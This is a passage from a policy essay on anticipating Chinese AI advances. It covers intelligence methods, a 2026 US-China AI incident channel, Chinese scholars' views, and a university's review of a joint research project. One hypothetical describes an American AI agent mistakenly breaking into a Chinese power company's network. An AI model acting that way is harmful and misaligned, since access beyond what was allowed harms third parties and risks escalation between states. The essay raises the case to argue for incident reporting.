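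Patents are less useful in AI than in slower fields because patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, when a language model is already several generations old. Purchases are a good guide to large factories and supercomputers, but they would have revealed nothing about the extra training behind GLM-5.3 or about an atom-based quantum computer made from ordinary laboratory parts.

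Government testing gives firmer evidence than company announcements do. It can also reduce alarm, as it did when Kimi K3 got only halfway through a simulated network attack. But testers need access to the model, and if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, American agencies would have to rely on paid access, which a company can withdraw.

Langan Riekhof and Lin propose the least familiar method, in which scientists work under a rival's constraints to see what that rival could build. In early 2024, an American team could have tried to train the best model possible on 2,000 GPUs with slowed connections. DeepSeek's published work already contained some of the main techniques. One full training run would have cost about $5.6 million, plus the cost of failed attempts. The same approach might have helped in 1947. A team told to fuel two Soviet reactors without foreign uranium would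 have had to consider lower-grade ore, and might have asked whether the Urals had any.

If the team succeeds, the exercise shows that a rival could do the same, but a failure shows little because the rival may have better people or a lucky idea. The exercise is also supposed to break American engineers' normal working habits, which they cannot forget. It still seems worth its fairly low cost, since any efficient methods the team finds would also be useful in the United States.

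Better collection would not stop officials from ignoring what others find. Langan Riekhof and Lin recount that in 1968 American analysts detected a Communist buildup in Vietnam but did not expect a major offensive during the Tet holiday. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, legal and cultural barriers kept agencies from sharing what they knew.

### Talks about AI incidents

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. In Washington that September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November. The White House uses "super intelligence"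 to mean AI in general, and said that both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

These are modest steps, and *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) called the Washington summit "short on breakthroughs". Three days later, Beijing welcomed the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

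In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington hoped to build a shared channel for reporting risks and to exchange standards for testing large models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, a difference that EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) presents as a clash of approaches. This disagreement need not stop the two countries from building the risk-reporting channel, which requires no global rules.

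An incident channel is meant to stop a government from treating an accident as an attack, though it would do little to reveal a secret breakthrough. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network by mistake, a quick call explaining what had happened, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, might prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971 to notify each other of accidental or unauthorized nuclear incidents that could lead to war.

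This kind of contact also fits the findings of the race models, because each side can learn how the other is behaving without learning the other's exact strength. But a caller might lie, or the other government might not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary.

Chinese academics have argued in some detail for US-Chinese channels to handle AI incidents. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes from a Tsinghua University center that has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution since 2019. Participants in the talks have written reports on terminology so that both sides mean the same thing by the words they use in a crisis. Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director,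 wants incident channels and joint discussions on testing, and argues that governments will find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous.

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the center, is more cautious about military matters. In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. Sun would build on that principle, but he considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic because neither side trusts the other enough for much openness. He thinks talks on civilian risks could go further.

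The essays by Xiao and Sun usefully show what Chinese experts will discuss, but they are not neutral. Xiao asks Washington to change its mindset and asks nothing comparable of Beijing. Unofficial talks are also less useful for warning than they might seem, because the participants are mostly policy scholars who may know little about unreleased models. The talks are more useful for agreeing on what counts as an incident before one happens.

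### Defenses that work whoever leads

Defenses reduce the harm from a surprise even when every warning fails, and organizations can adopt them without knowing which rival is ahead. An organization that has already moved to post-quantum encryption has much less to fear from a secret quantum computer that can break older encryption. A power company that can disconnect its control systems and run them by hand likewise has much less to fear from an unexpected cyberattack.

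Defenses also avoid the main conflict between the other options, because repairing American networks doesn't require cutting ties with Chinese scientists or trusting them. But people can prepare only for dangers they can roughly describe, and the owners of old equipment are often slow to act. Langan Riekhof and Lin therefore recommend both reducing surprise and becoming more resilient to it.

### One university's decision

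Suppose a computer scientist at an American university wants to study efficient model training with a group at a leading Chinese university. Each side would contribute a doctoral student, and they would test methods on small models and publish everything. A review committee has to decide whether to approve the project.

The committee first considers the partner. China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the Pentagon had added some of China's most prominent universities to a research security blacklist. One careful reviewer may treat a listing as decisive, while another may point out that a large university employs thousands of scientists and ask who funds this particular group and where its graduates work.

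If the partner is on a restricted list, NSF's planned policy would rule out an NSF grant. The text of the SIRA Act wouldn't cover private money, but the American scientist's laboratory may depend on federal overhead payments, and the committee would need to keep the accounts separate. Even a legal project could attract a Pentagon review. A university with large defense contracts may decide that one small project isn't worth the risk. That decision is reasonable for the university, but it isn't evidence that the project endangers the country.

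The reviewers next ask what the two sides would share. China's AI developers lack computing power far more than published ideas, so the committee should refuse the Chinese partners remote access to American computers. Lawyers should also check whether export controls cover any code the teams share before publication.

The benefit to the Americans is less obvious. DeepSeek already publishes its methods, so a project that only confirmed them would add little. The Chinese group might share records of failed experiments, or experience of training models on Huawei chips, which few Americans have. The American student may have to learn about those chips secondhand, because the Commerce Department warned in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate export controls.

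Reviewers could disagree most about who gains if the project succeeds. Suppose it finds a method that cuts the computing needed to train a model by a fifth. Developers in both countries could then train models as if they had 25 percent more computing power, and the ratio between the countries would not change. A reviewer who worries about the size of the American lead would see little harm in this result.

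A reviewer who worries about thresholds would see more risk in the project. Suppose the largest American site can supply 100 units of computing and a large Chinese site can supply 7. If a dangerous ability takes a training run of 8 units, only the American site can produce it. If the project cuts the run to 6.4 units, both sites can. The Chinese group might well have found the method alone a few months later, and American companies may already use it in secret, but the committee cannot check either possibility.

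If the partner is not on any list, the project looks worth approving, provided it uses private money, allows no access to American computers and includes a promise to share failed experiments as well as successful ones. If the partner is listed, refusal is easier to defend, though more because approval could endanger the university's other funding than because of the project itself. Either way, an approval should last only a year at first, so the committee can then check whether the Chinese group has shared its failures or only the results it was going to publish anyway.
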